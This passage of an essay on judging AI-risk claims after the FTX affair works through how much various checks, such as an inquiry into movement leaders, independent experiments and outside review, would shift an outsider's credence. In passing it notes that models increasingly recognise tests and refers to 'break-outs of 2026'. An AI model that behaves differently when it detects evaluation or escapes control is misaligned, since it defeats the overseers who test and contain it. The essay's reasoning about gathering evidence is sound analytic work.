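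Some checks are much more informative than others. The outsider starts at 13.5%, with the modest carry-over described earlier. If a public inquiry into how the movement's leaders judged Bankman-Fried found that they had judged their own affairs badly, her credence would fall to 12.6%. If it cleared them completely, her credence would rise to 16.4%. Members have good reasons to want such an inquiry, but she would learn very little about AI from it.

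An experiment on AI systems, run by people with no ties to the communities, might have a 0.6 probability of a bad result if the danger were real and 0.2 if it weren't. A bad result would raise her estimate to about 32%, and a good one would lower it to about 7%. Few experiments are that informative, and designing one would be hard because models increasingly recognise tests. But even a much weaker experiment would change her estimate more than anything she could still learn about FTX. Repeating the existing studies independently would be a cheap way to start.

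With even less effort, a member can write out the steps of the argument that convinced her and mark the ones she accepted because someone she admired said they were sound. She may then have only two or three to check.

Showing the argument to capable people outside these communities is the check most like Yarandi's third. The 2022 forecasting tournament came close to doing this. The superforecasters' low estimates should bother members a little, though they predate the break-outs of 2026. New readers, recruited without the communities' help and shown the present evidence, might answer differently.
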